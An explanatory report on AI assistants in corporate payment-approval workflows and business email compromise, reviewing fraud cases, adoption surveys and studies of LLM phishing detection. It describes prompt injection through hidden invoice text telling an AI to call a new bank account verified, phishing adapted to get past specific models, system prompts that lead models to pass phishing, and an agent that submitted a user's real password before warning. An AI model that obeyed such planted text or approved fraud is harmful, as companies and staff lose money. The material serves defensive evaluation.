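# Do AI assistants in approval workflows make staff more or less vulnerable to fraud?

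## How does fraud get through an approval workflow, and what do AI assistants do there?

An approval workflow is the series of steps by which an organisation checks and authorises a request, such as a payment or a change of bank details, before acting on it. Many finance departments now use AI assistants in those steps. These are language-model tools inside staff software that summarise a request, draft the reply, flag what looks suspicious or answer questions about it. An assistant may catch a fraud that a tired member of staff would have missed. It may also make a fraudulent request easier to approve by reducing a criminal's email to a few tidy lines. There is evidence for both effects, but most of the experiments tested members of the public judging emails or text messages, and few tested finance staff approving payments.

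### From request to release

A purchase usually begins with a request from the department that wants the goods. Once a manager agrees, the company sends the supplier a purchase order. The supplier delivers the goods and sends an invoice. Accounts payable, the team that pays suppliers, matches the invoice against the order and the supplier record, the company's stored entry for that supplier, which includes its bank account. The approver, who decides whether the request goes ahead, then approves the payment, and someone else releases the money through the bank.

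Companies give these steps to different people so that nobody can both invent a debt and pay it. Accountants call this separation of duties. The City of Cincinnati's *Electronic Funds Transfer Audit* describes a typical split, in which a city department enters the payment request, the purchasing office keeps the suppliers' bank details and approves any change to them, and a division of the finance department generates the payment file.

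Suppose a fraudster breaks into the mailbox of a supplier that has sold packaging to a company for years, and reads the correspondence. Just as a bill falls due, the fraudster emails the company from the usual contact's address. The email includes an invoice for $48,000 and a note saying that the supplier has changed banks and asking the company to pay into the new account. The company did order the boxes and receive them, and the amount is right.

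The change to the supplier record is the only step that affects where this payment goes, so it is the step the fraudster needs to get through. Once the new account number is in the record, everyone later in the workflow compares the payment with an entry that is already wrong and finds that the two agree. Matching won't stop the payment, because it tests whether the company owes the money, and it does. A senior manager's signature won't stop it either, because the purchase was legitimate.

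A treasury professional described almost exactly this in the Association for Financial Professionals' yearly survey of payments fraud (AFP, 2026). A scammer took over a key supplier's mailbox and sent bogus invoices, which staff processed "in the normal way with all approval steps". Meanwhile the scammer asked to change the bank details, and someone entered the new ones before the treasury team could confirm them.

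Baltimore's city government lost more than $1.5 million in a similar way. According to CBS News, a fraudster gained access to a supplier's account in Workday, the city's finance software, and in January submitted several requests to change the supplier's bank account, along with fake voided checks. Two accounts payable employees approved the change in February. The city sent $803,384 two days after the new account took effect and another $721,237 in March. It learned of the fraud only because the fraudster's bank noticed suspicious activity. City policy did not require employees to verify requests independently, through a channel the requester did not supply, such as a phone number already on file. The second approval seems to have added little protection, presumably because both employees were looking at the same forged papers.

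The Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* also focuses on the supplier record. It includes specialists' advice to confirm that a supplier is real before adding it, and to scan the list for suppliers that share a bank account. These are good checks against invented suppliers, but they would help less in the packaging case, where the supplier is real and the new account may appear nowhere else in the company's files.

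### Business email compromise

The packaging email is a case of business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as an executive, colleague or supplier by email to obtain a payment. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, it was the second most costly kind of internet crime, after investment fraud. Victims filed 24,768 complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Losses were $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024. CyberScoop reported that wire transfers accounted for most of this fraud.

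These figures are a rough guide to what goes wrong in approval workflows, because they leave out victims who never complained and include people who were not approving anything for an employer. One was a Missouri home buyer of retirement age who received false instructions, supposedly from a title company, to wire over $1.3 million. AFP's survey is more relevant because its 465 respondents were treasury practitioners at US organisations. Of those organisations, 74% encountered business email compromise in 2025, and 39% had received genuine emails that fraudsters had intercepted. Such interception makes the packaging email very hard to tell from a real one.

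Criminals don't always need a stolen mailbox. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails that it detected between 3 and 5 August 2026, nearly 88% of them sent to users in the United States. The senders posed as chief executives and other leaders of the recipients' companies and asked accounts payable staff to pay nearly $50,000 through the Automated Clearing House, the US network for transfers between banks.

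Each email opened with a short note in which the supposed executive approved the "invoice below" and told the recipient to ask if a PDF was needed. A detailed invoice for an annual subscription to ServiceNow, a business software company, followed the signature. It had ServiceNow's logo, itemized lines, a due date and the target company's name in the billing section. Below the invoice, the attackers had added two "forwarded" messages in which the executive and ServiceNow's president appeared to discuss the purchase. All of it was fake, and Microsoft found no sign that anyone had broken into ServiceNow. The attackers had registered a lookalike ServiceNow domain on 31 July, along with another domain to receive the replies.

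This attack targets a different step from the packaging email. There was no real debt, so a clerk who looked for a purchase order to match the invoice would normally have found none. The email could work only if the clerk accepted the executive's approval, and the conversation below it, in place of that check. Microsoft did not explain the amount, but the attacker may have chosen a sum just below a round number to avoid needing senior approval. In AFP's survey, 94% of organisations require senior management to sign off on transactions above some threshold.

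The emails contained clues that a careful reader could notice. The sender's address did not match the display name, some subject lines had misspellings such as "ACH Parment", and the forwarded messages lacked the headers that real forwarding leaves behind. The story was also slightly inconsistent, because in the thread the executive asked for the invoice to go straight to the recipient, but in the email the executive sent it.

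It is unclear how much of this AI did. Microsoft pointed to long explanatory comments in the emails' code, labelled sections and very uniform templates, all common in AI-written code, but said these signs do not establish how much of the content AI had generated. It also did not report how many companies paid. The FBI linked only 135 of the 2025 complaints of business email compromise to AI, with losses of $30 million, about 1% of the total. That is better read as a minimum than as an estimate, because victims usually cannot tell how a criminal wrote an email.

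Automation clearly lets attackers reach many people quickly. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes another automated campaign, from the second quarter of 2026, that reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. That averages fewer than two people per organisation, so colleagues who compared their emails would have been unlikely to notice a pattern.

Staff still often trust a payment request because it appears to come from someone they know. *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey of 750 US finance and accounting staff by Yooz, which sells accounts payable software. In the survey, 49% said they had approved or nearly approved an unusual payment request without extra checks because it seemed to come from a trusted source. As a vendor, Yooz has an interest in alarming figures, and "nearly approved"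 includes people who stopped in time. But the respondents handle payments as part of their job, unlike the participants in most of the experiments.

### What the assistant takes over

"Using an AI assistant" can mean several different things in an approval workflow, and they differ in what the approver no longer does personally.

Even summarizing, which looks like the mildest use of an assistant, can hide signs of fraud. The approver of the packaging invoice opens the request and finds a short summary: known supplier, $48,000, order matched, bank details updated. All of that is accurate, but the approver no longer reads the email and so doesn't see the sender's full address, the odd phrasing or the layout. Most of the clues in the fake ServiceNow emails were of this kind, and a summary of the email's content could easily leave them out.

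When an assistant drafts the reply to the supplier, it may write a confirmation that the company has noted the new account. The approver no longer has to put into words what the company is agreeing to, which is a point when they might have questioned the request. The reply also goes to whoever sent the request. If that is the fraudster, even a well-phrased question about the new account will get a reassuring answer.

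An assistant that flags suspicious requests passes the others without comment, so the approver no longer chooses which ones deserve a closer look. This helps if the assistant flags the packaging email. If it doesn't, the approver may take the missing flag to mean that the request has been checked and found sound, when it means only that the tool didn't detect anything suspicious.

An approver can ask an assistant with access to company records whether a bank account is the one a supplier usually uses. The assistant searches old invoices, emails and the supplier record and replies in a sentence, so the approver no longer opens the record or sees which document the answer came from. The fraudster's own email may by now be among the company's documents, and an answer based on it doesn't confirm that the account belongs to the supplier.

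Finally, an assistant can act by itself. Vendors call this kind of software an agent. It might match the invoice, update the bank details and schedule the payment, and involve a person only when something falls outside its rules. Routine cases then have no approver in the ordinary sense. If one agent has permission both to change the supplier record and to prepare the payment, the company has also undone the separation of duties, even if its organisation chart assigns those tasks to different people.

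### How common the tools are

Surveys disagree widely about how many finance teams use AI. When the research firm Gartner surveyed 183 finance chiefs and senior finance leaders in May and June 2025, 59% said their finance function used it, up from 58% in 2024 and 37% in 2023, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *Finance AI Adoption Remains Steady in 2025* (2025). A year later, WICPA's *Most midsized companies now use AI for financial planning, survey finds* (2026) put the share at 86% of 431 finance leaders. Some of that gap may be real growth, but much of it probably comes from differences in who was surveyed and what counted as use. A team running a pilot and a team using AI on every invoice could both answer "yes". Gartner (2026) warned finance chiefs that counts of pilots and tools do not prove that AI is delivering value.

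Among the finance functions in Gartner's 2025 survey that had adopted AI, 49% used it to organise and retrieve information, 37% to automate accounts payable and 34% to detect errors and anomalies (Gartner, 2025). Counting those that had not adopted AI, a little over a fifth of all the functions surveyed used it in accounts payable. "AI" here includes older kinds of software as well as language models.

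Official statistics are broader but do not single out finance departments. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed a US Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered. Around 18% of firms used AI. The finance sector, which covers firms such as banks and insurers rather than finance teams inside other companies, had one of the highest rates, and the share reached 50% to 60% among its very large firms. Where workers used generative AI, the most common tasks were writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%), which correspond fairly well to drafting, answering questions and summarizing. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that workers sometimes use AI when their firm has not formally adopted it. An approver who pastes the packaging email into a chatbot, for example,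 adds an assistant to the workflow even if nobody decided that it should have one.

Agents were rarer, at least until recently. PYMNTS's *CFOs That Already Love Gen AI Are Most Ready for Agentic Applications* found that in September 2025 nearly 7% of finance chiefs at large US companies had them in live finance workflows and another 5% were running pilots. The 7% figure is more than a year old and probably too low by now. But as late as June 2026, the consultancy BCG judged in *Applying Agentic AI in the Finance function for transformative impact* (2026) that most finance functions were still using AI to help staff rather than to run whole processes.

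By contrast, only 17% of organisations in AFP's survey used AI to combat payments fraud. The samples differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many of the assistants now in finance departments are there to save time, and that nobody chose or tested them for their ability to spot a fraudulent request. The demand for speed is real. PYMNTS's *Accounts Payable Fraud in the Age of AI* reported that only 12% of 150 US finance executives surveyed in November 2026 strongly agreed that their approval controls keep up with the speed and volume of payments. The payments company Bottomline co-produced the survey.

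### Terms for judging the judges

Researchers use the same few measures whether the judge is a person or an assistant. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 requests to change a supplier's bank details are fraudulent, like the packaging email. The base rate is the share of all requests that are fraudulent, here 1%. The hit rate, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of fraudulent requests that the judge correctly identifies. A judge who catches 9 of the 10 has a hit rate of 90%, and the tenth is a missed fraud. A false alarm is a genuine request that the judge takes for a fraud, such as one from a supplier who really has changed banks.

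When fraud is rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the judge is good. If this judge also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 genuine requests, it will raise about 50 false alarms alongside its 9 correct flags. An approver who follows up every flag will then find an honest supplier about five times out of six.

Anyone can reach a perfect hit rate by calling everything a fraud. Researchers therefore also use sensitivity, written d′, which measures how well a judge separates fraudulent from genuine requests apart from any general leaning towards suspicion. The formula is

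d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The judge above scores 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. A more suspicious judge with a 98% hit rate and 19% false alarms would also score about 2.9: that judge stops more frauds, bothers many more honest suppliers, and is no better at telling the two apart. Someone who flags fraudulent and genuine requests equally often scores zero.

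Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking and judgment, as when the approver sees no flag on the packaging email and skips the phone call to the supplier. Overreliance is when the approver goes along with the assistant and the assistant is wrong. Prompt injection is an attack on the assistant in which someone plants text in a message or document that the assistant reads and follows as an instruction. The fraudster might hide white text on the white page of the $48,000 invoice, telling any AI system to describe the new bank account as already verified.

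## How well do AI models detect fraudulent requests on their own?

AI models are good at spotting ordinary phishing, meaning emails that try to trick people into opening a link, entering a password or sending money. In several tests, models caught more than 90% of these emails. But their scores can fall sharply when a company gives them unhelpful instructions or an attacker puts in more effort. Most of these tests also used emails with malicious links, while a request to change a supplier's bank details may not contain a link.

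### What a message can and can't show

The packaging email in the earlier example came from the supplier's real mailbox. A model could check it for odd wording, such as sudden urgency or a style unlike the supplier's. It could also check the sender's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign) and whether any link leads to a site unconnected with the sender. If it can search company files, it could compare the request with old invoices and the supplier record.

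The email's wording and address help very little here, because the fraudster has read the correspondence and can copy its style, and the address is genuine. The email also contains no link. The records show that the account is new, but the fraudster already says so in the email.

However well a model reads, it can't tell from an email alone whether a supplier has really changed banks. A fraudulent request can have exactly the same text and sender address as one the supplier's bookkeeper would send after a genuine change. Telling them apart requires independent verification.

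Even experts sometimes cannot tell from a message's text alone whether it is a scam. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) used 2,742 messages collected from Reddit, image searches and paid online workers. The researchers labelled 802 of them (29%) "uncertain" because classifying them required outside information, such as the sender's address or the background of a link. A security company that repeated the exercise on about 60,000 messages put 33% in that category. The best models chose the right label out of "scam", "clean" and "uncertain" only about 65% of the time. Those models are now old, and these were mostly consumer messages, but a better model given the same text would still lack the information needed to classify the uncertain cases.

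Links are a weaker clue in invoice fraud than they used to be. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026), Park, Lee and colleagues analysed 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. Most asked the reader to visit a website, but among invoice-themed emails, the share that directed the reader to offline contact, such as a phone call, rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. The false story was often in a PDF attached to a short message. An assistant that reads only the message would have little to judge, and one that checks links might find none.

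### High scores on ordinary phishing

The best-known early result comes from Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They first gave five models 20 emails, five of them genuine, and asked separately what each email's intention was and how suspicious it was on a scale from 1 to 10. The models caught much more phishing when asked about suspicion. On that question, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified all 20 emails correctly, but Mistral's model raised many false alarms.

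In an approval workflow, an assistant that summarizes a payment request reports what the sender wants, which is close to the task that models do worse at. A company can't assume that a model that recognizes a fraud when asked about it will also mention the fraud in a summary.

Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 363 phishing emails and 18 genuine ones. It caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate because it is based on only 18 emails. A model that wrongly flagged 15% of genuine emails would still classify all 18 correctly about one time in twenty.

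The published percentages imply that all ten misses came from the 53 everyday phishing emails taken from online databases, of which the model caught 81%. Oddly, it caught every one of the more elaborate emails written by human experts and AI models. One possible reason is that 301 of the 363 phishing emails came from AI models using the same prompt template, so they may have resembled each other more than real attacks would. Claude also often cited the sender's address as suspicious, but in the packaging case that address is genuine.

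Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 detected phishing emails with over 90% accuracy. They also found that attackers could exploit such detectors, for example through prompt injection or by using several languages.

### The same model under different instructions

A company that sets up an assistant usually gives it standing instructions, known as a system prompt, which apply to every email and which staff may never see. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested how much these instructions matter. In the test, called PhishNChips, 11 models judged 2,000 emails, half of them phishing, under each of 10 system prompts, which gave 220,000 judgments in all. Each time, the model decided whether to proceed with the link in the email or block it.

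The most extreme result came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It let through under 1% of the phishing emails when it was instructed to protect the user and err on the side of caution, but 97% when its prompt described it as a busy executive's assistant. The second prompt included the line "Don't waste time on excessive verification for normal business communications." A finance department that wants faster approvals could easily write a similar instruction in good faith.

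Under the cautious prompt, GPT-4o-mini also blocked roughly 83% of genuine emails. The other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. On average, the 11 models let through 7% of phishing emails and blocked 57% of genuine ones under the cautious prompt, compared with 55% and 26% under the efficiency prompt. An accounts payable team would probably switch off an assistant that blocked more than half of its genuine emails.

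Litvak also tested two of Google's Gemini models to separate the effect of the standing instructions from the effect of the question asked about each email. Security-minded standing instructions raised the hit rate by 32 percentage points in one model and 37 in the other. Security-minded questions raised it by an average of 1 point in one model and 11 in the other. These questions helped when the standing instructions were neutral, which fits what Heiding and colleagues found, but lowered the hit rate when the instructions already stressed security.

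The models did better when told what to check. In ordinary phishing, the sender's domain and the link's domain rarely match, because attackers tend to send from one place and host the fake page somewhere else. Litvak wrote a prompt that made this comparison the main test, and GPT-4o-mini then caught 93.7% of phishing with 3.8% false alarms. The new instruction raised the model's sensitivity (d′), its ability to tell phishing from legitimate email, to about 3.3, from roughly 1.4 under the cautious prompt. It also made the model less suspicious overall.

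Litvak warns that narrow instructions can make strong models worse, since several caught less phishing with them than with general instructions. That seems a little harsh given the results for GPT-5.2, which caught 94.7% of phishing under the general prompts but blocked 51.7% of genuine emails. Under its best narrow prompt, it caught 93.4% and blocked 2.0%. Most companies would accept that trade if their email looked like the test emails.

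### When the attacker controls the evidence

An attacker can register a domain for about $10 and use it for both the sender's address and the link, so that the domains match. PhishNChips included 73 emails of this kind, many with ordinary business stories, such as a supplier contract that needed review. The table shows average hit rates across the 11 models.

| Standing instruction | Ordinary phishing | Phishing with matching domains |
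|---|---|---|
| Plain task, no advice | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| Be cautious | 93.1% | 96.6% |
| Check that domains match | 84.6% | 43.1% |
| Check domains, distrust the content | 92.4% | 46.5% |
| Check domains, block if in any doubt | 98.6% | 87.9% |

Detection fell by about half with the two prompts that relied most heavily on the domain check. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 98.7% to 30.1%. The models caught 81% of these emails without being told to compare domains, so the emails were not especially hard to recognise.

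The models' written answers help explain the drop. Under the basic domain-check prompt, they let through matching-domain emails 457 times and gave more than a few words of explanation in 281 of those cases. Litvak found that 98% of these explanations followed the prompt's logic that an email is probably genuine if the domains match.

The models were right that the domains matched, and they followed their instructions in treating a match as a sign of legitimacy. That inference works against careless attackers, whose domains usually differ, but it fails against an attacker who chooses both domains and can make them match. In about a tenth of the explanations, the model noted something strange but discounted it. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast called the path in one link "unusual" but wrote that this "does not override domain consistency".

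The same problem could affect other checks in an approval workflow. For example, a company might tell its assistant to trust invoices that cite a valid purchase order number. This is a sensible check, but a fraudster with access to the supplier's mailbox could copy a valid number from a purchase order there.

Litvak tried to fix the prompt by warning the models that matching domains don't guarantee safety and telling them to consider whether the domain was well known and the request plausible. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate on the matching-domain emails rose to 76.7%, with 8.2% false alarms overall. GPT-5.2 caught 98.6% but blocked 36.1% of genuine emails, and Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 67.6% of them. The models also lacked the knowledge they needed to follow the new instructions. They couldn't look up when a domain was registered, so they seem to have judged it by how its name sounded. GPT-4o-mini,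 for example, described one attacker's domain as "established".

These percentages may not hold in a finance department. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the emails, and the design excluded urgency and requests for verification from the genuine ones, although real suppliers do chase late payments. The sender's domain also matched the link's domain in 98.4% of the genuine emails, which made prompts that relied on matching look more accurate. When Litvak tested 100 other genuine emails in which the domains differed, the basic domain-check prompt led GPT-4o-mini to block 72% of them and Grok to block 89%. Emails from a supplier that sends invoices through an outside billing service would have the same mismatch.

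Half the emails were phishing, so the results also don't show how far false alarms can outnumber frauds when fraud is rare. However, the models didn't see past correspondence or the results of the technical checks that email systems run on senders, both of which might have helped them. Each model's results on matching-domain emails are uncertain by 10 to 12 percentage points because there were only 73 such emails. The models were also deciding about links, and none had to judge a change of bank details.

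A stolen mailbox gives the attacker even more control than a purchased domain. Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, used the email archive of the failed energy firm Enron to simulate phishing inside a company. AI models played the employees and were told to watch for phishing, which came from colleagues' real accounts. The researchers measured the chance that a judge would rank a phishing email as more suspicious than a genuine one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The simulated employees scored 0.81 when the attacker picked a target at random, 0.56 when the email came from the target's manager and 0.46 when it came from the manager's manager.

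These models were imitating employees, which may have made them deferential, so a model set up only to detect fraud might do better. The result is still relevant to business email compromise, where the supposed sender is often an executive. A genuine address removes one of the most useful clues to fraud, and the sender's rank makes an unusual request seem more normal.

### Comparing the request with company records

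Company records give a model evidence that doesn't come from the sender. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from an early design for an attack on AI agents in simulated workplaces. An email that seemed to come from a trusted colleague asked for a change of payment details. The agent compared the details with five other sources in the company's files. All five matched each other but not the email, so the agent flagged the request as a likely business email compromise.

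This is encouraging, because the agent used the kind of evidence that a careful approver would use. But it is a single episode from the design of a test, so it doesn't show how often agents would do the same. The check also works only if the company's records are accurate, since the agent accepted false details when they also appeared in the company's files.

Even reliable records show only that something has changed. A supplier that really has moved to a new bank will also send an email that contradicts every earlier invoice. An agent that flagged every such conflict would catch the packaging fraud, but it would also flag every honest supplier with a new account. Those flags would still be useful if they prompted independent verification, but ordinary software could produce them by comparing two account numbers.

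In *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery*, Palma, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to look for hijacked business advertising accounts at Meta. The agent found 92% of them, but only 25% of the accounts it flagged were compromised. When the agent only investigated and a separate set of rules and statistical checks made the final decision, the share of correct flags rose to 44.6%, but the share of hijacked accounts found fell to 66%. The agent was better at finding possible cases than at deciding which were real, though the exact numbers may not carry over to supplier records.

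Sometimes the supplier commits the fraud. Srivastava and Paul's *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) included sellers who had the right domain and payment address but charged 15% to 70% more than the quoted price. An identity check finds nothing wrong with such sellers. The study's detectors flagged only 3% of them, because honest prices often moved by similar amounts. The payments were automated and typically under a cent, and a company with a fixed-price purchase order could spot a wrong total much more easily.

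### Newer models and tougher emails

More recent tests show that models have become much better at detecting familiar phishing but perform much worse on emails written to get past a particular model. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested six models as inbox assistants, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All six detected every phishing email from a set of public collections and complied with none of the requests. Some of those collections date from the mid-2000s, so the emails are a poor guide to current attacks, and the models may have seen them in training.

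The researchers then used another AI model to write new phishing emails and adapt them to each assistant's responses. GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.7-Plus did much worse on these, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash held up comparatively well. In a test of nine other models, four detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45% of the requests.

This test counted missing a phishing email separately from obeying it. An assistant got credit for detection only if it reported, archived or ignored the email, or unsubscribed from the sender. An assistant that replied with a harmless question had missed the phishing but had not complied. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 often missed the adapted emails but complied much less often than Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.7-Plus. In an approval workflow, a harmless reply is better than a payment, but it still starts a conversation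 with the fraudster.

A model can also recognise a fraud and still fall for it. In *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (2026), Meller describes a test in which models handled email, passwords and web pages across 30 workplace scenarios. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 opened a link to a fake login page, submitted the user's real password and only then warned that the page might be phishing. The eight models scored between 35% and 92% for safety without guidance, and between about 95% and 99% with 1,200 words of general security advice. 1Password sells password management software and wrote both the test and the advice, so an outside team might find a smaller gain. Still, the gain fits Litvak's finding that instructions can matter as much as the choice of model.

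Tests on invoices are rarer. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which AI-built tools compare 60 supplier invoices with the agreed terms and flag those that a person should review. This is closer to accounts payable work, but it tests whether a tool can detect discrepancies, not impostors, so the packaging invoice would probably pass.

All the models named in these tests are older than the strongest ones now in use, and there seems to be no published test of the newest models on business email compromise. Current models probably read suspicious emails better than GPT-4o-mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, so their hit rates on ordinary phishing may be higher. It is much less clear that they would do better on the packaging email, because the information needed to judge it is outside the message. A useful test would give them real supplier correspondence, access to the company's records, and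 a mix of genuine and fraudulent requests to change bank details. It would also count a recommendation to call the supplier as a separate answer, since that is often the right one.

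## Do people catch more fraud when an assistant advises them?

People catch more fraud when an assistant gives them an accurate verdict on messages they otherwise struggle to judge. In one experiment, participants' accuracy rose from 71% to 93% with this kind of help. In another, people with an AI verdict got 98% right, while people without help got 51%. Several other experiments found little or no gain. In those, the assistant was often wrong or only pointed out clues, or participants already caught nearly every scam. All of these experiments used emails, text messages or chats, and nobody had to approve a payment.

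### Large gains from accurate verdicts

In *Can You Walk Me Through It?*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested SmishX, a system that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check text messages for phishing. SmishX follows any link in the message to its final destination, looks up the domain's history, takes a screenshot of the page and searches for the real website of the brand the message mentions. It then writes up to four sentences giving a verdict, the reasons for it and advice.

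The researchers recruited 125 people in the United States, 40% of them aged 65 or older. Each person judged ten text messages, five of which were phishing. They first decided alone whether a message was genuine, then read SmishX's explanation and decided again. SmishX was right about all ten messages. Participants' accuracy rose from 71.2% to 92.8% after they read the explanations.

Most of that gain came from genuine messages, which accounted for about 180 of the roughly 270 additional correct answers. Participants were very suspicious at first and mistook 41% of genuine messages for phishing, but only 11.5% after reading the explanations. The share of frauds they missed fell from 17% to 2.9%. These rates imply that sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.2 to 3.1, so participants had become much better at telling the two kinds of message apart, not just more trusting.

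SmishX could reassure people about a genuine message because it had followed the link and found the company's real website. The packaging email has no link, so an assistant would have no equivalent check.

Participants were wrong every time they overruled SmishX. They rejected its verdict on 11.5% of genuine messages, often because they distrusted a shortened link that SmishX had already followed. They also rejected it on 2.9% of phishing messages, in some cases because the message fitted their own circumstances, such as a package delivery. An approver expecting an invoice from the packaging supplier could dismiss a correct warning for the same reason.

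The explanations don't seem to have taught people to recognise phishing by themselves. Before seeing SmishX's verdict, participants judged 71% of messages correctly in the first half of the survey and 72% in the second. They saw only ten messages, so this doesn't rule out learning over months of use. But their confidence in their own ability to detect phishing did rise, from 3.4 to 3.6 on a five-point scale. Most participants (77.6%) never opened the detailed report behind the short explanation, although 68% wanted it to remain available.

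*A Defensive Mirroring Framework for Explainable Detection of AI-Enabled Spear Phishing*, by Stavrakas, Crichigno and Hikmet, reports an even larger effect at the University of South Carolina. The researchers divided 207 people into three groups and showed them real emails from a large university's mail system, half of them phishing. The group without help got about 51% right. The second group also saw raw technical findings about each email from outside databases, such as the age of a domain or past reports of abuse, and got about 77% right. The third group saw an AI verdict with a short explanation based on this kind of evidence, and got about 98% right.

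The difference between 77% and 98% is how much people gained when the system interpreted the evidence for them. A lay reader may not know whether a three-month-old domain is suspicious. However, the verdict and the explanation always appeared together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. A participant who copied an accurate verdict without reading the explanation would have scored as well as one who studied it.

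The same is true of SmishX. Copying the assistant's advice does no harm when the advice is right, but flawed advice misled some participants in a follow-up by Wang and colleagues and in a survey of 489 people described in *Phishing User Guidance*.

### Why the unaided group did no better than chance

The unaided group in South Carolina labelled 50.3% of the phishing emails and 49.7% of the genuine ones as phishing, which is about as accurate as guessing. Unaided participants did better in every other study that reported accuracy. They got 71% right in the SmishX study and between 72% and 95% in the rest.

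One likely reason is that the participants did not know the organisation. Stavrakas and colleagues recruited them through a directory of nonprofits in South Carolina, while the emails came from a university with more than 50,000 users. An outsider wouldn't know how the university's IT department writes to staff, which software it uses or whether a named official exists. The researchers also stripped personal information from the emails, which may have removed some clues.

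The low starting point made a very large gain possible. An approver who has dealt with the packaging supplier for years would already know much more, so an assistant would probably add fewer percentage points. But that knowledge doesn't always protect the approver, because an email that refers to the right order and contact may convince an experienced approver more easily than it would convince an outsider.

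### Two sensitivity figures for one group

The South Carolina paper gives two very different values for the sensitivity of the group with AI verdicts. Its text puts d′ at about 4.3, which follows from that group's overall hit rate of 0.991 and false-alarm rate of 0.029:

d′ = z(0.991) − z(0.029) = 2.37 + 1.90 ≈ 4.3

But the paper's table of sensitivity scores lists 2.475 for the same group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.426 to 2.524, far below the 4.3 in the text. The text and the table nearly agree for the other two groups, with scores of about 0 for people without help and between 1.4 and 1.5 for people given raw indicators.

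The paper does not explain the gap, but the two figures probably come from different ways of averaging. The figure in the text seems to come from pooling everyone's answers and applying the formula once, while the figure in the table may be an average of each participant's separate score. Separate scores are a problem for anyone who made no mistakes, because a hit rate of 100% gives an infinite d′. Researchers often avoid this by counting a perfect result as half a mistake. Someone who caught five phishing emails out of five would then get a hit rate of 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

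The group's published rates fit a test with five phishing and five genuine emails per person. The highest possible score on such a test would be 2.56 (1.28 + 1.28), for a participant who made no mistakes. The rates also imply that the 67 people in this group made about 13 mistakes in total. Each mistake would lower one person's score by about 0.44, which brings the group's average down to 2.48, almost exactly the figure in the table.

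If this reconstruction is right, both figures come from the same nearly perfect answers. The table's 2.475 is low because the test was too short to produce a much higher figure, so it isn't evidence of a smaller effect. The 4.3 is more comparable to the SmishX study's 3.1, which also comes from pooled answers. But the 4.3 is still uncertain, since three more missed frauds would have cut it to about 4.0.

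### Help that people liked but that changed little

The largest experiment with a null result is *Lending a Hand* (Schiller, Scheidt and colleagues, 2026). In a realistic setting, 453 people sorted emails into phishing and legitimate, some of them using anti-phishing support systems like those in many email programs. The systems made no significant difference to accuracy, and one that used tooltips (small boxes that appear when the pointer rests on something) did slightly worse than the others. Participants still appreciated the systems and considered them helpful.

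These tools are not necessarily AI assistants. *Towards an Empirical Study to Determine the Effectiveness of Support Systems* (Schiller, Adamsky and Benenson, 2023), an earlier paper on the study's design, described such systems as highlighting aspects of an email, which leaves the user to decide what they mean. The null result therefore applies more to an assistant that points out an unusual address than to one that calls the email a fraud.

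Context such as the contact list had more influence on how participants classified the emails, and so did hovering over links, which shows where they really lead. Neither would help much with the packaging email, and finding the supplier's address in the contact list could even make the request look safer.

Clues can help if people know how to use them. *Better Together* (Berens, Schaub and colleagues, 2024) found that TORPEDO, a tool focused on links, outperformed a video about phishing, and that people who had both did better than people who had only the tool. The raw indicators in South Carolina also raised accuracy by about 26 percentage points. Schiller's experiment therefore doesn't show that clues are useless, but a company can't assume that staff will benefit from them without some instruction.

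A chatbot that gives verdicts can also fail to help. In *The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection* (Morales Flores, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2025), 140 people judged four emails in a mock Gmail inbox with a chatbot's help, and another 155 judged the same emails without it. The chatbot users got 70.8% right and the others 72.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

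The researchers deliberately picked two emails that the model had classified correctly in advance and two that it had got wrong. It had called a genuine Amazon message phishing and a work-from-home scam legitimate. There was little reason to expect an assistant that was wrong about half the emails to help people judge them better. On the Amazon message, 19.4% of chatbot users were right, compared with 28.2% of the others, although this difference too could be due to chance.

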